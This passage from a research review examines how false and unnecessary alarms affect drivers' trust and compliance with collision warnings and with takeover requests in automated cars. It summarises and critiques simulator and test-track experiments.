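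The four dangerous events that developed gradually are a better test of the cry-wolf effect, because all three systems gave the same alarm. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked most often. They and the drivers with the accurate system slowed more, while drivers who had received false alarms and those with no system steered more often. Lees and Lee infer that the false alarms had made drivers slow to comply, so that they braked too little and had to swerve.

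The warnings helped distracted drivers despite the false alarms. Those with any of the three systems lifted off the accelerator sooner than those with none. Undistracted drivers with the accurate system reacted later than those with no system, possibly because they had begun to wait for the alarm.

Trust followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, drivers' mean trust rating was 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the system with false alarms. The rating for the system with false alarms was significantly lower than the other two.

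No measure differed between the groups in the final, sudden event. Each driver experienced it only once, and with eight people in each combination of system and distraction, the experiment could detect only large effects. Distraction did not significantly change the effect of alarm type on trust or braking, but the experiment could have missed a smaller effect here too. Collisions were rare and fairly evenly spread across the groups.

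### Hidden hazards and quieter warnings

Drivers who can see a hazard can check a warning about it almost immediately. In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) studied warnings about hazards that drivers could not yet see. These warnings rely on data from other cars and roadside sensors, which can reveal a cyclist behind a row of parked vehicles before the driver could see one. This makes the experiment similar to a takeover request, where the driver must often start to act before finding out why.

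Eighty drivers spent about 45 minutes in a simulator and met 12 conflicts with hidden road users. Twenty drove without warnings. The other sixty were split into groups of ten, and each group had a system that was either always correct or also gave eight incorrect alarms, so that 60% of its alarms were correct. The incorrect alarms were either false, with nobody there, or unnecessary, with someone there such as a pedestrian who stayed at the kerb. Every group with warnings saw a symbol on a simulated head-up display, in the driver's view of the road, and half of these groups also heard a tone.

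With the tone, the type of system accounted for about 24% of the variation in when drivers began to brake (η² = 0.24). Drivers who had received false alarms braked 0.13 seconds later than the average for the three groups, and those who had received unnecessary alarms braked 0.14 seconds earlier. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.8 metres in 0.13 seconds. With the symbol alone, the type of system made no significant difference (η² = 0.04). The test of whether the tone changed the effect of system type narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057).

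Naujoks and colleagues also counted near misses, in which the driver came within one second of reaching the other road user.

| System | Near misses with symbol and tone | Near misses with symbol only |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 12% | 6% |
| 60% correct, with false alarms | 19% | 9% |
| 60% correct, with unnecessary alarms | 1% | 16% |

Drivers without warnings had a near miss in 78% of the conflicts, so even a system with false alarms prevented most near misses. Drivers who used the system began to brake about 0.9 seconds sooner than unassisted drivers.

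The results in the tone groups closely match Lees and Lee's, but in the symbol-only groups the drivers with unnecessary alarms had the most near misses. That difference was not statistically significant. Each percentage comes from only ten drivers, so a few careful or careless people could have produced the difference, or the 1% in the tone group. For the groups with the tone, the paper gives an odds ratio of 4.38 for near misses with false alarms compared with the always-correct system, but the raw counts (23 near misses in 119 trials against 14 in 120) give about 1.8. The larger figure probably applies to one of the four traffic situations, because the regression allowed the effect to vary between them.

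Drivers did notice unnecessary alarms. They rated the reliability of the always-correct system at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the system with unnecessary alarms and 2.65 for the one with false alarms. But only false alarms made them rate the warnings as significantly less helpful and understandable. Ratings fell after false alarms even in the symbol-only groups, where behaviour did not change, so attitude and compliance did not change together here either. Neither type of error affected whether drivers said they would use the system every day.

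Naujoks and colleagues recommend less urgent warnings, which drivers may find easier to forgive. They add that the symbol was in the driver's line of sight and took almost no effort to read, so false alarms might do more damage if drivers had to look away from the road. A takeover request has to get the attention of someone who may be watching a film, so it can't be as unobtrusive as the symbol, and the results with the tone are more relevant to it.

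### The order and number of false warnings

A single false alarm can have a large effect if it comes first. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts that ask drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car behind them. Such a system predicts the emergency vehicle's route, so an alert is false if the vehicle turns off before reaching the driver. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023), an earlier experiment with 110 drivers, found that false alerts made drivers slower to move over, but it lacked the statistical power to show whether the order of true and false alerts mattered.

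In the new experiment, 80 drivers drove on a simulated motorway at 120 km/h and received three alerts, each about 18 seconds before the emergency vehicle was due to pass. The first alert was false for half the drivers, and the second was false for the other half. The experimenters measured how long each driver delayed the emergency vehicle.

| Order of alerts | Mean delay at first true alert | Mean delay at second true alert |
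|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.5 s | 4.0 s |

At the first true alert, drivers who had already received a false one caused about five times as much delay as those who had not. By the second true alert, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the order of true and false alerts matters less than the proportion that have been false. They cite earlier research on collision warnings in which false alarms made no difference when they were few, but did when they were the majority of alarms.

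The figures fit this explanation. Before its first true alert, the second group had received only false ones. Before the third alert, each group had received one true and one false alert. Nobody had told the drivers what the system was for, yet those whose first alert was true moved over almost immediately, so people seem to trust an unfamiliar alert until it proves false. One true alert then restored much of the lost compliance. But the experiment had no group that received only true alerts, so it can't show whether either group had fully recovered.

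Half of the drivers heard a spoken alert and half saw a message on the instrument panel. The spoken alert led to shorter delays (an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 for the message), but the order effect did not differ significantly between the two alert types. The immunity Naujoks's drivers showed with a silent symbol may therefore depend on where the symbol appears.

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found a more complete loss of response. They showed young drivers dashcam clips of one to five seconds and played beeps to warn of a hazard. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. The beeps helped drivers answer faster, by roughly 0.4 seconds when the beep came half a second before the hazard, even though the system gave no beep for one hazard in five.

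In the second experiment only half the clips contained a hazard, and some beeps were false. For one group of drivers 80% of the beeps were correct, and for another only 50%. Neither group detected hazards any faster or more accurately with a correct beep than with no beep. The data were at least 12 times more likely if the beeps had no effect on detection than if they had one. False beeps made drivers quicker to answer that a clip was safe, which shows that they heard the beeps.

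This conflicts with simulator experiments in which unreliable warnings still helped. Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in a session. Several earlier experiments had eight or fewer false alarms, while theirs had at least 20. They also argue that whether an alarm is false or unnecessary depends on how the driver interprets it. In a continuous simulated drive, something nearby could usually have triggered the alarm, so drivers may excuse errors they would not excuse in a short clip.

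Both explanations are plausible, but neither was tested directly. The two experiments differed in the share of clips with a hazard and in the task, as well as in the false alarms. The drivers may also not have needed the beeps, since they were watching the screen and detected more than 90% of the hazards anyway. The distracted drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment, by contrast, benefited from a system whose alarms were mostly false. A driver using conditional automation who has looked away from the road can't dismiss a takeover request as redundant the way a driver watching the screen could dismiss a beep.

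Frequent false alarms can also make drivers respond to more of them, the opposite of what the cry-wolf account predicts. In *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, a dissertation on collision warnings, Kaß (2019) describes an experiment by Cummings and colleagues (2007) in which drivers correctly ignored 98% of false alarms when a quarter of the alarms were false, but only 61% when three-quarters were. In another experiment, Maltz and Shinar (2004) also found more needless braking as false alarms increased. Some drivers evidently become more cautious, much as Manzey's students kept checking alarms that were nearly always wrong.

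### Annoyance over nine weeks

Paid volunteers may tolerate alarms in a laboratory that they would hate in their own cars. Lerner, Dekker and colleagues (1996), in *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance*, put alarm equipment in the cars of 15 people for nine weeks while they drove as usual. The alarms sounded at random, regardless of traffic. To imitate checking a warning, the experimenters placed a small light on the passenger-side pillar. If the light was blinking, the alarm counted as "real" and the driver earned four dollars for pressing a button. Otherwise, the alarm was inappropriate, and the driver lost money by pressing the button.

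There were three real alarms a week. The rate of inappropriate ones varied from four an hour to one every eight hours. Most were beeping tones, but in one condition a recorded voice said "check light" about once an hour.

Drivers rated their annoyance each day on a nine-point scale. Four tones an hour annoyed them most, with a mean rating of 3.85. One voice warning an hour was about as annoying, and significantly more annoying than one tone an hour. Reducing the rate from one tone an hour to one every eight hours made little further difference. Annoyance showed no trend over the nine weeks. Four tones an hour and one voice warning an hour were also the only conditions that drivers rated below the midpoint for acceptability.

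Ratings varied widely between drivers. A third of the drivers gave mean ratings of 2 or less, while in the two worst conditions 40–50% of ratings were at or above "tolerable", the middle of the scale. Lerner and colleagues conclude that tones should not come much more often than once an hour, and that even this rate might not be broadly acceptable for real warnings, which provoke stronger emotions.

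As the rate of alarms rose, so did the share that were false. These people drove about 13 hours a week, so for every three real alarms they heard roughly 52 inappropriate ones at a rate of four an hour, and fewer than two at a rate of one every eight hours. They may have been reacting to the interruptions, to the poor predictive value, or to both. The limit for takeover requests is probably lower, since taking over a car is much more trouble than glancing at a light.

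### Whether an understandable cause protects compliance

Lees and Lee's experiment and the tone groups in Naujoks's experiment support the claim that drivers keep complying if they can see why an alarm sounded. In both, unnecessary alarms did not measurably reduce compliance with later true alarms and may have increased it. According to Naujoks and colleagues, compliance fell after both false and unnecessary alarms in a third simulator experiment, by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001). Roadside objects triggered the unnecessary alarms in that experiment. Drivers may consider such objects a weaker reason for an alarm than a car moving into their lane, even if they can tell what the sensor detected.

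The two supporting experiments were also short, with drivers receiving 12 unnecessary alarms in one and eight in the other, all within an hour. Kaß, who ran four simulator studies of such alarms, found that drivers responded moderately at first and less strongly as they received more alarms. Responses were also weak in two long-term field studies that Kaß reviews, where drivers braked after only 19% and 30% of unnecessary collision alarms, compared with 82% in Lees and Lee's simulator. Drivers in the field could often foresee that the conflict would resolve itself, because the car in front was about to turn off or they were about to change lanes, and ignoring the alarms led to no collisions.

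It is sensible for drivers to learn to ignore alarms that need no response, and dangerous only if they also respond less to true alarms. There is little evidence on whether they do so over longer periods. Kaß cites a three-week study by Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in which 42 drivers used lane departure warnings on real roads. The drivers responded more slowly to a warning if the previous one had been unnecessary than if it had been correct. However, a warning counted as unnecessary if the driver did not steer within six seconds, so tiredness or relaxation could explain both the lack of response to one warning and the slow response to the next, without any effect on trust. Kaß judges the overall effects of unnecessary alarms on responses and acceptance to be "rather uncritical".

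The protection may also depend on what drivers take the alarm to mean. In Lees and Lee's system with unnecessary alarms, 29% of alarms were correct by the designers' count. Every alarm coincided with a vehicle doing something worth watching, however, so all of them were correct as prompts to look at the road. A monitoring request is also a prompt to look at the road, so an understandable cause could protect compliance with it in much the same way. A takeover request also requires the driver to take control, and someone who has put down a book and taken the wheel for a lorry that only drifted may understand the reason and still think that the car should have handled the situation itself.

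## Simulator and test-track experiments with false takeover requests

Few experiments have tested takeover requests that an automated car issues when nothing on the road requires them, and most found little harm. Drivers trusted a car that issued false requests more than one that missed hazards, and no experiment clearly shows that a false request delays the response to the next true one. But drivers usually received few false requests and had little chance to refuse them, so these results are limited evidence that false requests are harmless.

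### Trust after false requests and after misses

In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) studied 59 students who played Tetris in a desktop simulator while the car drove itself. Each student encountered eight situations, such as a deer on the road or a bus that stopped suddenly, over two drives of about 15 minutes. For 16 students, all eight takeover requests were needed. For another 22, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false. For the remaining 21, the car failed to issue a needed request at those four points. The experimenters had told the second group that the car might give false alarms and the third that it might fail to detect obstacles.

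Mean trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.97 with no errors, 7.70 with false requests and 5.60 with misses. Only the miss group differed significantly from the others. Because the false requests had not significantly reduced trust, Ayoub and colleagues left that group out when they trained a program to predict trust from bodily signals.

A difference of 0.27 points is small, considering that four of the first six requests were false. But with groups of 16 and 22, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation or more. The average may also hide brief losses of trust, because the students rated their trust every 25 seconds, mostly while nothing was happening. If trust had fallen by two points for one minute after each of the four false requests, the average over 30 minutes would have dropped by about 0.27, the same as the observed difference.

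Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, exposed drivers to more errors. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 who had never used automated driving each completed six 18-minute simulated drives over two sessions. Half of them also searched for a letter on a tablet while the car drove. Each drive contained 15 events in which the road was either blocked or clear and the car either issued a takeover request or stayed silent. All the errors were false requests in three drives and misses in the other three. The car was right in 93%, 80% or 60% of events, making one, three or six errors per drive. Drivers had learned about both types of error during practice.

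These percentages are shares of events, and false requests made up a larger share of the requests. In the least reliable drive with false requests, the car issued six false requests and at most nine needed ones, so at least 40% of its requests were false. All the errors came in the nine middle events, where at least two-thirds of the requests were false.

Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event. When the car made several errors per drive, they trusted it significantly more if the errors were false requests than if they were misses. Trust rose slightly when the car began to respond correctly again, but did not return to the level of the most reliable drives. Every drive included errors, so the experiment can't show how much a single false request lowers trust.

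### A finding that the errors cannot explain

*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people trusted a car more with false alarms than with misses. The experiment provides little support for this and did not involve takeovers. Thirty people, nearly all students, rode in a simulated car through fog towards a junction. A display showed what the car had detected and suggested either braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose by pressing a key. The experimenters had covered the steering wheel and pedals.

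Each participant completed 16 trials, half of them "false-alarm events" and half "miss events", named for the error the car could make, whether or not it made one. In a false-alarm event the junction was empty, but the car might detect a pedestrian and suggest braking. In a miss event a pedestrian was about to cross, but the car might detect nobody and suggest driving on. The paper describes the events this way in its account of the design and in its discussion, but its description of the task reverses them, putting the pedestrian in the false-alarm events. If the task description were correct, the finding about trust would be reversed.

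The car was always right for ten participants, right 75% of the time for another ten, and right half the time for the rest. Before each trial, participants read the car's chance of success, worded in one of two ways. The table shows mean trust on a five-point scale, averaged over both wordings.

| Car's suggestions correct | Trust in false-alarm events | Trust in miss events | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
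| 100% | 4.10 | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 3.48 | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 3.13 | 3.06 | 0.07 |

The difference was about as large for people whose car never made an error as for the others, so errors are unlikely to be the cause. People may feel less comfortable when a pedestrian is about to step in front of their car. The difference may also not be statistically significant. The paper reports it as significant but gives an *F* value of 2.844, the same value it gives for the effect of wording, which it reports as non-significant (*p* = 0.092).

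The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a cry-wolf effect. Between trials, the experimenters reminded participants that the next car had a different system from a different supplier, so participants had little reason to trust it less because of earlier errors. The three groups followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions, close to the share that were correct, and 98% of participants' choices were right, so they must largely have been judging the junction for themselves. Compliance did not differ significantly between false-alarm events (77%) and miss events (75%).

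### The response to the next request

Chen and Liu measured drivers' takeover time at the event after a false request, the delay that matters most for the cry-wolf effect. Drivers were 0.14 seconds faster, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.355). At the event after a miss, they were 0.41 seconds slower, which was significant (*p* = 0.007).

The reported *t* value for false requests implies a standard error of about 0.15 seconds, or a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 seconds faster to 0.16 seconds slower. This makes a long delay unlikely under these conditions, but a delay of 0.13 seconds, like the one that Naujoks and colleagues found in braking, remains possible. By comparison, in the laboratory experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people with a false-alarm-prone aid took 1.3 seconds longer to respond to a true alert than people with a perfect one.

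A recent false request may even have helped drivers respond to the next one. Events came about once a minute, so a driver who had just taken the wheel unnecessarily was probably still alert. On a long motorway journey, a driver might have hours to become absorbed in a film again before the next request.

The slower response after a miss is harder to interpret. Chen and Liu see it as a sign that misses leave drivers less ready to take control. But drivers were also 0.65 seconds slower in the miss events themselves than when the car issued a needed request. Among drivers with the tablet task, the gap was 1.57 seconds when the car was 93% reliable (6.09 seconds compared with 4.52). In the least reliable drive with misses, six of the nine middle events were misses, so one miss often followed another. Chen and Liu don't say whether they excluded these cases from the analysis. If they didn't, part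 of the 0.41-second slowdown after a miss may come from the lack of a request at the next event rather than from the driver's memory of the last one.

Wrong information about a real hazard can slow drivers too. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had a small humanoid robot speak to 30 drivers in a simulator. Half of them heard only true information, while for the other half, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong. The experimenters call this 67% reliability, but the figure refers to the robot's information and not to the takeover requests, which accompanied real difficulties such as road works and fog.

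Drivers with the unreliable robot took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over after the spoken request ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for drivers with the accurate robot. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the first group spent the extra time looking for evidence of what the robot had told them. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A false request could cause the same kind of doubt, but this experiment did not test that.

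### Two experiments on a test track

DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, and Dresden University of Technology have run two experiments in a real car at the Lausitzring track. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes the first, which had 36 participants. Some watched the road and others did a visually demanding task on a tablet. After several uneventful laps, the experimenters tested one false request and three kinds of miss, in which the car drove over a stop line, drifted towards the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid a nonexistent obstacle. DEKRA's *Automated driving* adds that participants did not know the real purpose of the study.

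People with the tablet task and people watching the road all took over successfully after the false request. When the car gave no warning, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed in the tablet group, depending on the situation, compared with 24% to 61% in the group watching the road. The false request was clearly less dangerous than the missing warnings, but taking over successfully after it doesn't show how people would respond to the next request.

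DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes the second experiment, which examined trust more closely. Forty-nine people with no experience of highly automated cars each took a 40-minute drive, during which they could read, answer emails or do something else. They believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick hidden behind a low partition. After several laps, each person received one takeover request. For some it had no apparent cause, while for others the display showed "sensor malfunction". A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

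After the false request, people spent about 44% of their time looking at the road and the car's controls, up from 35% before. The increase was similar after the explained request. Trust fell overall, but not significantly more after a false request than after an explained one. DEKRA does not give the size of each group or the trust scores, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

Despite the extra attention, nobody took over in time when the car drifted. Six people steered back late but successfully, and 40 responded too late or not at all. False requests can therefore make drivers look up more often without making them effective monitors. Every driver had received a request of one kind or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the extra attention helped a little.

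On average, people had their hands on the wheel 5.1 seconds after a request. Four people never tried to take control, though DEKRA's account doesn't make clear whether this was after the request or during the drift. The experiment measured changes in reliance, but it could not measure whether compliance fell because there was no second request.

### Trust also falls after a needed request

False and explained requests had similar results, so any request may reduce trust somewhat. Two simulator experiments published in 2019 support this possibility. In the first, 31 people on a simulated motorway received two takeover requests when the automation reached its limits. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned between the requests, signalling a fault and stopping at the roadside. The second experiment had 47 participants and no takeover requests. Some participants learned in advance that reflections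 from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice.

The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale, combining the two groups in the first experiment for the takeover requests.

| Event | Before | Just after | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
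| Second takeover request | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction without an explanation, second experiment | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with an explanation, second experiment | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after the first request and recovered during the next stretch of automated driving. After the second request it was still falling when the experiment ended, so the results don't show whether it would have recovered. Malfunctions caused a temporary fall in trust unless they were explained in advance. But the groups were small, with 11 people who got no explanation and 12 who did, and the experimenters tested for a fall in each group separately instead of directly comparing the changes in trust between groups.

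An experiment on false requests needs a comparison group that receives the same number of needed requests. Without one, researchers may attribute a loss of trust to the error when the interruption alone would have caused it. In Ayoub's experiment, which had such a group, false requests reduced trust little or no more than needed ones did.

### When the automation switches itself off

In Ayoub and colleagues' simulator, the automation switched itself off at every request. If the driver did not take over in time, the simulator announced an emergency stop to prevent a crash. Taking the wheel is therefore very weak evidence that the driver believed the request, because even a driver who was certain that the road was clear would still have had to steer once the automation was off.

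Meyer's rule assumes that ignoring a false request costs nothing. When the automation switches itself off, ignoring one does have a cost, which we can call *s*. As before, *k* is the cost of a needless takeover, *L* the cost of ignoring a real need, and *p* the predictive value. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k*, and ignoring the request costs *pL* + (1 − *p*)*s*. As long as *s* is smaller than *k*, responding is the better choice when

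$$p > \frac{k-s}{k-s+L}$$

If ignoring a real need is 20 times as bad as a needless takeover, the driver should respond whenever the predictive value is above about 4.8%, assuming *s* is zero. If *s* is 80% of *k*, this threshold drops to about 1%. If *s* is at least as large as *k*, the driver should respond to every request, even if all of them are false. *s* is far larger than *k* when a car is left unsteered on an open road, and the same may be true when a production car slows to a standstill on a motorway because its driver does not respond.

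High compliance in such an experiment is therefore no evidence that drivers still find the requests credible. How quickly they look up and touch the wheel, and how well they then drive, may be better evidence. Ayoub and colleagues analysed trust but not takeover times, so their experiment can't show whether the false requests slowed drivers' responses.

The next table compares what participants experienced and what the experimenters could measure. In Li's experiment, the requests were suggestions to brake.

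| Experiment | False requests per person | What participants knew beforehand | Could they decline? | Response to a later request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | 4 of 8 | False requests were possible | Hardly, since the automation switched off | Not reported |
| Chen and Liu | 10 over three drives | Both types of error | Not reported | 0.14 s faster, not significant |
| Li and colleagues | About 0, 2 or 4, depending on the group | The chance of success, in words | Yes, by pressing the other key | Each trial had a supposedly new system |
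| Taylor and colleagues | None, but some information was wrong | They could refuse | Yes, and the car avoided the obstacle | 0.91 s slower with the unreliable robot |
| DEKRA, second experiment | 1 or none | The car supposedly drove itself | Yes, since a hidden driver had control | No second request |

Taylor and colleagues came closest to measuring refusal of a takeover request. They told drivers that complying was optional, and the car avoided the obstacle by itself if a driver refused. Drivers still refused only 9 of 240 requests (just under 4%). In the drives where a robot explained each request immediately, the robot's accuracy made no significant difference to compliance. When drivers had to ask for the explanation, those with the unreliable robot complied less often (*p* = 0.035). There were so few refusals that a few people's choices could account for this result. The drives in which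 people had to ask also always came second, so drivers in the unreliable-robot group had already completed one drive with an unreliable robot.

This suggests that the switch-off is not the only reason for high compliance. People largely comply with requests from an experimenter's car, even when refusing is safe. But because none of the robot's requests was false, the experiment can't show how often people would refuse after several false ones.

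Time pressure may also lead people to comply. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied drivers who could follow or reject a simulated car's suggestions, for example to avoid another vehicle. They first asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from possible outcomes. They then scored each decision by its average value,

$$pG + (1-p)\bar{G}$$

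where *p* is the car's accuracy, *G* is the perceived gain or loss if the suggestion is right and $\bar{G}$ is the gain or loss if it is wrong. In two experiments with 54 drivers each, those with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best possible score. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious action, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested.

Taking the wheel is usually the cautious response to a takeover request, so a short deadline could prevent a cry-wolf effect by leaving drivers no time to consider whether the car's earlier requests were needed. A longer deadline would help them prepare, but it would also give them time to doubt the request. An experiment could test this by giving drivers a history of either false or needed requests, then issuing the same true request with a deadline that varies between drivers, and leaving the automation on until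 the driver acts.

### Why the cry-wolf effect appears so weak

For most of these drivers, answering every request was sensible. Half of the requests in Ayoub's experiment were needed, and the students lost almost nothing when interrupted, because the Tetris pieces did not move until the player dragged them. When *k* is close to zero, a driver following Meyer's rule should respond even at a very low predictive value. A driver on a work call would lose more from an interruption. None of the experiments came near the very low predictive values that occur when takeovers are rarely needed.

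The number of false requests may matter as well as the proportion of requests that are false, as Song and Wolfe suggested for hazard warnings. Students in Ayoub's study received four false takeover requests, and drivers in DEKRA's study received at most one. Drivers in Chen and Liu's study received ten, but over two sessions that also included three drives without any false requests. That study's analysis combined results from all the reliability levels, so a delay that appeared only after many false requests would have been hard to find.

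However, a small number of errors is not a complete explanation. Dixon's students became much slower with an aid whose alerts were true 56% of the time, a higher share than in Ayoub's false-request group. They could check a gauge before responding. A driver looking at a tablet also has to look up to find the hazard, but does so whether or not the request is credible. The time spent checking may therefore be part of the time that any takeover requires.

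Warning drivers about errors in advance probably protects trust. Ayoub's students expected errors, and Chen and Liu's drivers had experienced errors in practice. In the 2019 experiments, trust did not fall significantly after a malfunction if people already knew what could cause one. DEKRA's participants believed the car could drive itself, and their trust fell after a single request. The evidence that a warning also protects compliance is weaker, because Dixon's students responded slowly even though they knew what kind of error to expect. Car owners may also have forgotten what they read in the manual by the time they get their first false request.

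Drivers may react more strongly to misses because of the danger more than the type of error. A false request in a simulator leads to a few seconds of unnecessary driving, but a miss can lead to a collision. Several of Li and colleagues' participants mentioned the severity of hitting a pedestrian, while one pointed out that needless braking could cause a rear-end collision in real traffic. Drivers might judge a false request as harshly as a miss if it led to a sudden stop with a lorry close behind.

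DEKRA's second experiment complicates this explanation. Most participants did not recognise the drift into the oncoming lane as dangerous, and it had no major effect on their heart-rate variability. Yet participants spent 54% of the time afterwards looking at the road and controls, more than after the takeover request. An error evidently doesn't have to frighten people to make them more watchful, although they had experienced two problems by then, which may explain some of the increase.

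The comparison with misses also assumes equal numbers of errors. In Ayoub's averages, four misses lowered trust by 2.37 points and four false requests lowered it by 0.27, which, taken at face value, implies that one miss reduces trust as much as nearly nine false requests. The ratio is very uncertain because the smaller loss was not statistically significant. But even a nine-to-one ratio would not justify every reduction in the request threshold, because when takeovers are rarely needed, avoiding one more miss can require dozens of extra false requests.

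### Lost comfort and disuse

A false takeover request can reduce how much drivers benefit from the automation, even if they still respond promptly to every request. Drivers in DEKRA's experiment initially had about 65% of their time free for reading or other activities, and about 56% after the false request. DEKRA's traffic psychologist, Thomas Wagner, describes this drop in reliance as a loss of driving comfort.

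A single explained request caused a similar loss, so the DEKRA experiment gives no sign that a false request is worse for comfort than a needed one. The problem with false requests may be that they add interruptions. If the effect builds up with each request, a car that issues five requests for every needed one could leave its driver watching the road most of the time. If drivers return to their books after half an hour without incident, the loss would be much smaller. DEKRA analysed gaze over periods of ten minutes, which is too short to show which of these happens.

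Drivers may also stop using the automation altogether, which researchers call disuse, but these experiments gave them little opportunity to do so. Chen and Liu's car resumed automated driving after each event, and Taylor's instructions required drivers to hand control back when prompted. DEKRA's participants had agreed to ride in what they believed was an automated car. An owner who finds the requests irritating can leave the system switched off and would then receive none, so an experiment that counts only responses to requests would not detect disuse.

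## Experiments with advance requests, likelihood information and explanations

A car with a low request threshold interrupts its driver often, but it does not have to request a full takeover each time. It can first prompt the driver only to watch the road, or show how likely it is that a takeover will be needed. It can also explain a request afterwards, so that the driver understands why an unnecessary one was made. The test for the cry-wolf effect is whether drivers still respond to such signals after receiving many of them.

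### Monitoring requests

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested a car that asked drivers to watch the road before places where a takeover was likely. They recruited 41 people and analysed the driving of 38. The drivers played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h. Each drive passed five zebra crossings, and at two of them pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a parked truck.

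In one drive, the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before every crossing, followed seven seconds later by a takeover request if there were pedestrians. In the other, it issued only the takeover request, five seconds before it would have hit the pedestrians. Everyone did both drives, in varying order. The monitoring request depended only on the car's position on a map, so no takeover request followed it at three crossings out of five.

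| Measure | With monitoring request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request began | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Hand on the wheel (mean) | 0.38 s before the takeover request | 2.64 s after it |
| Start of braking after the takeover request (mean) | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Minimum time to collision (mean) | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Time spent looking at the road between crossings | 18% | 16% |

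Drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner after a monitoring request. Lu and colleagues calculate that this takes about another 13 km/h off the car's speed in hard braking. The minimum time to collision, a measure of how close the car came to hitting someone, was 0.27 seconds longer. Drivers looked at the road about equally often between crossings in both drives, so the extra requests did not stop them from playing their games. They braked at only one of 114 empty crossings. They reported more confidence in the system with monitoring requests, even though most of those requests did not lead to a takeover, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred that system.

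Much of the gain probably comes from earlier notice, since drivers had 12 seconds to prepare in one drive and five seconds in the other. A car that demanded a full takeover 12 seconds before every crossing would also have prepared its drivers, but three of every five takeovers would have been unnecessary. The experiment did not test such a car, so it can't show how much annoyance or lost trust the milder request avoids.

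In a third drive, the car issued monitoring requests at two empty crossings and then at one with pedestrians, where no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although they were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been waiting for the takeover request. The others started braking 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.82 seconds at their second takeover request in the earlier drive.

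Lu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the takeover request, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The interviews support this interpretation, but the two empty crossings just beforehand may also have led drivers to expect the third to be empty. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because this drive always came last and its crossings were always in the same order.

### Preparation after requests that came to nothing

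Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, re-examined videos of the same drivers to see whether their compliance with monitoring requests changed during the drive. They adapted Breznitz's measures of protective behaviour, recording whether drivers prepared, how soon and how fully. Two raters scored the position of each driver's hands and feet in the seven seconds after the request, giving the highest scores to a hand on the wheel and a foot over the brake.

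Every driver looked up after every monitoring request. What they did with their hands and feet varied more. The order of the crossings was random, so by the third crossing some drivers had already taken over twice in that drive and others not at all.

| Takeovers at the first two crossings | Hands prepared at the third | Feet prepared at the third |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 of 3 drivers | 4 of 4 drivers |
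| None | 3 of 6 drivers | 0 of 4 drivers |

Preparation tended to fall after a request that was not followed by a takeover and to rise after a real takeover, as the cry-wolf account predicts. But the groups are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues report these trends without a significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a *p* value of about 0.03 for the feet and 0.46 for the hands. The result for the feet is also the most striking of several comparisons, so it is more likely to be due to chance than a *p* value of 0.03 suggests.

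Some of the difference may also reflect how people were sitting, because a foot counted as prepared if it was already near the pedals when the request came. "None" refers only to this drive. Everyone had taken over once in practice, and some had already completed the drive with takeover requests only. Comparing two takeovers with none can't show how much of the gap comes from empty requests making drivers complacent and how much from real takeovers making them more careful.

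If drivers stop preparing, they may lose much of the monitoring request's benefit. At the second takeover, drivers with a foot over the brake began braking after 1.20 seconds on average, compared with 2.00 seconds for those whose feet were away from the pedals. Cautious people may both prepare more and brake sooner, so foot position may not account for the whole difference.

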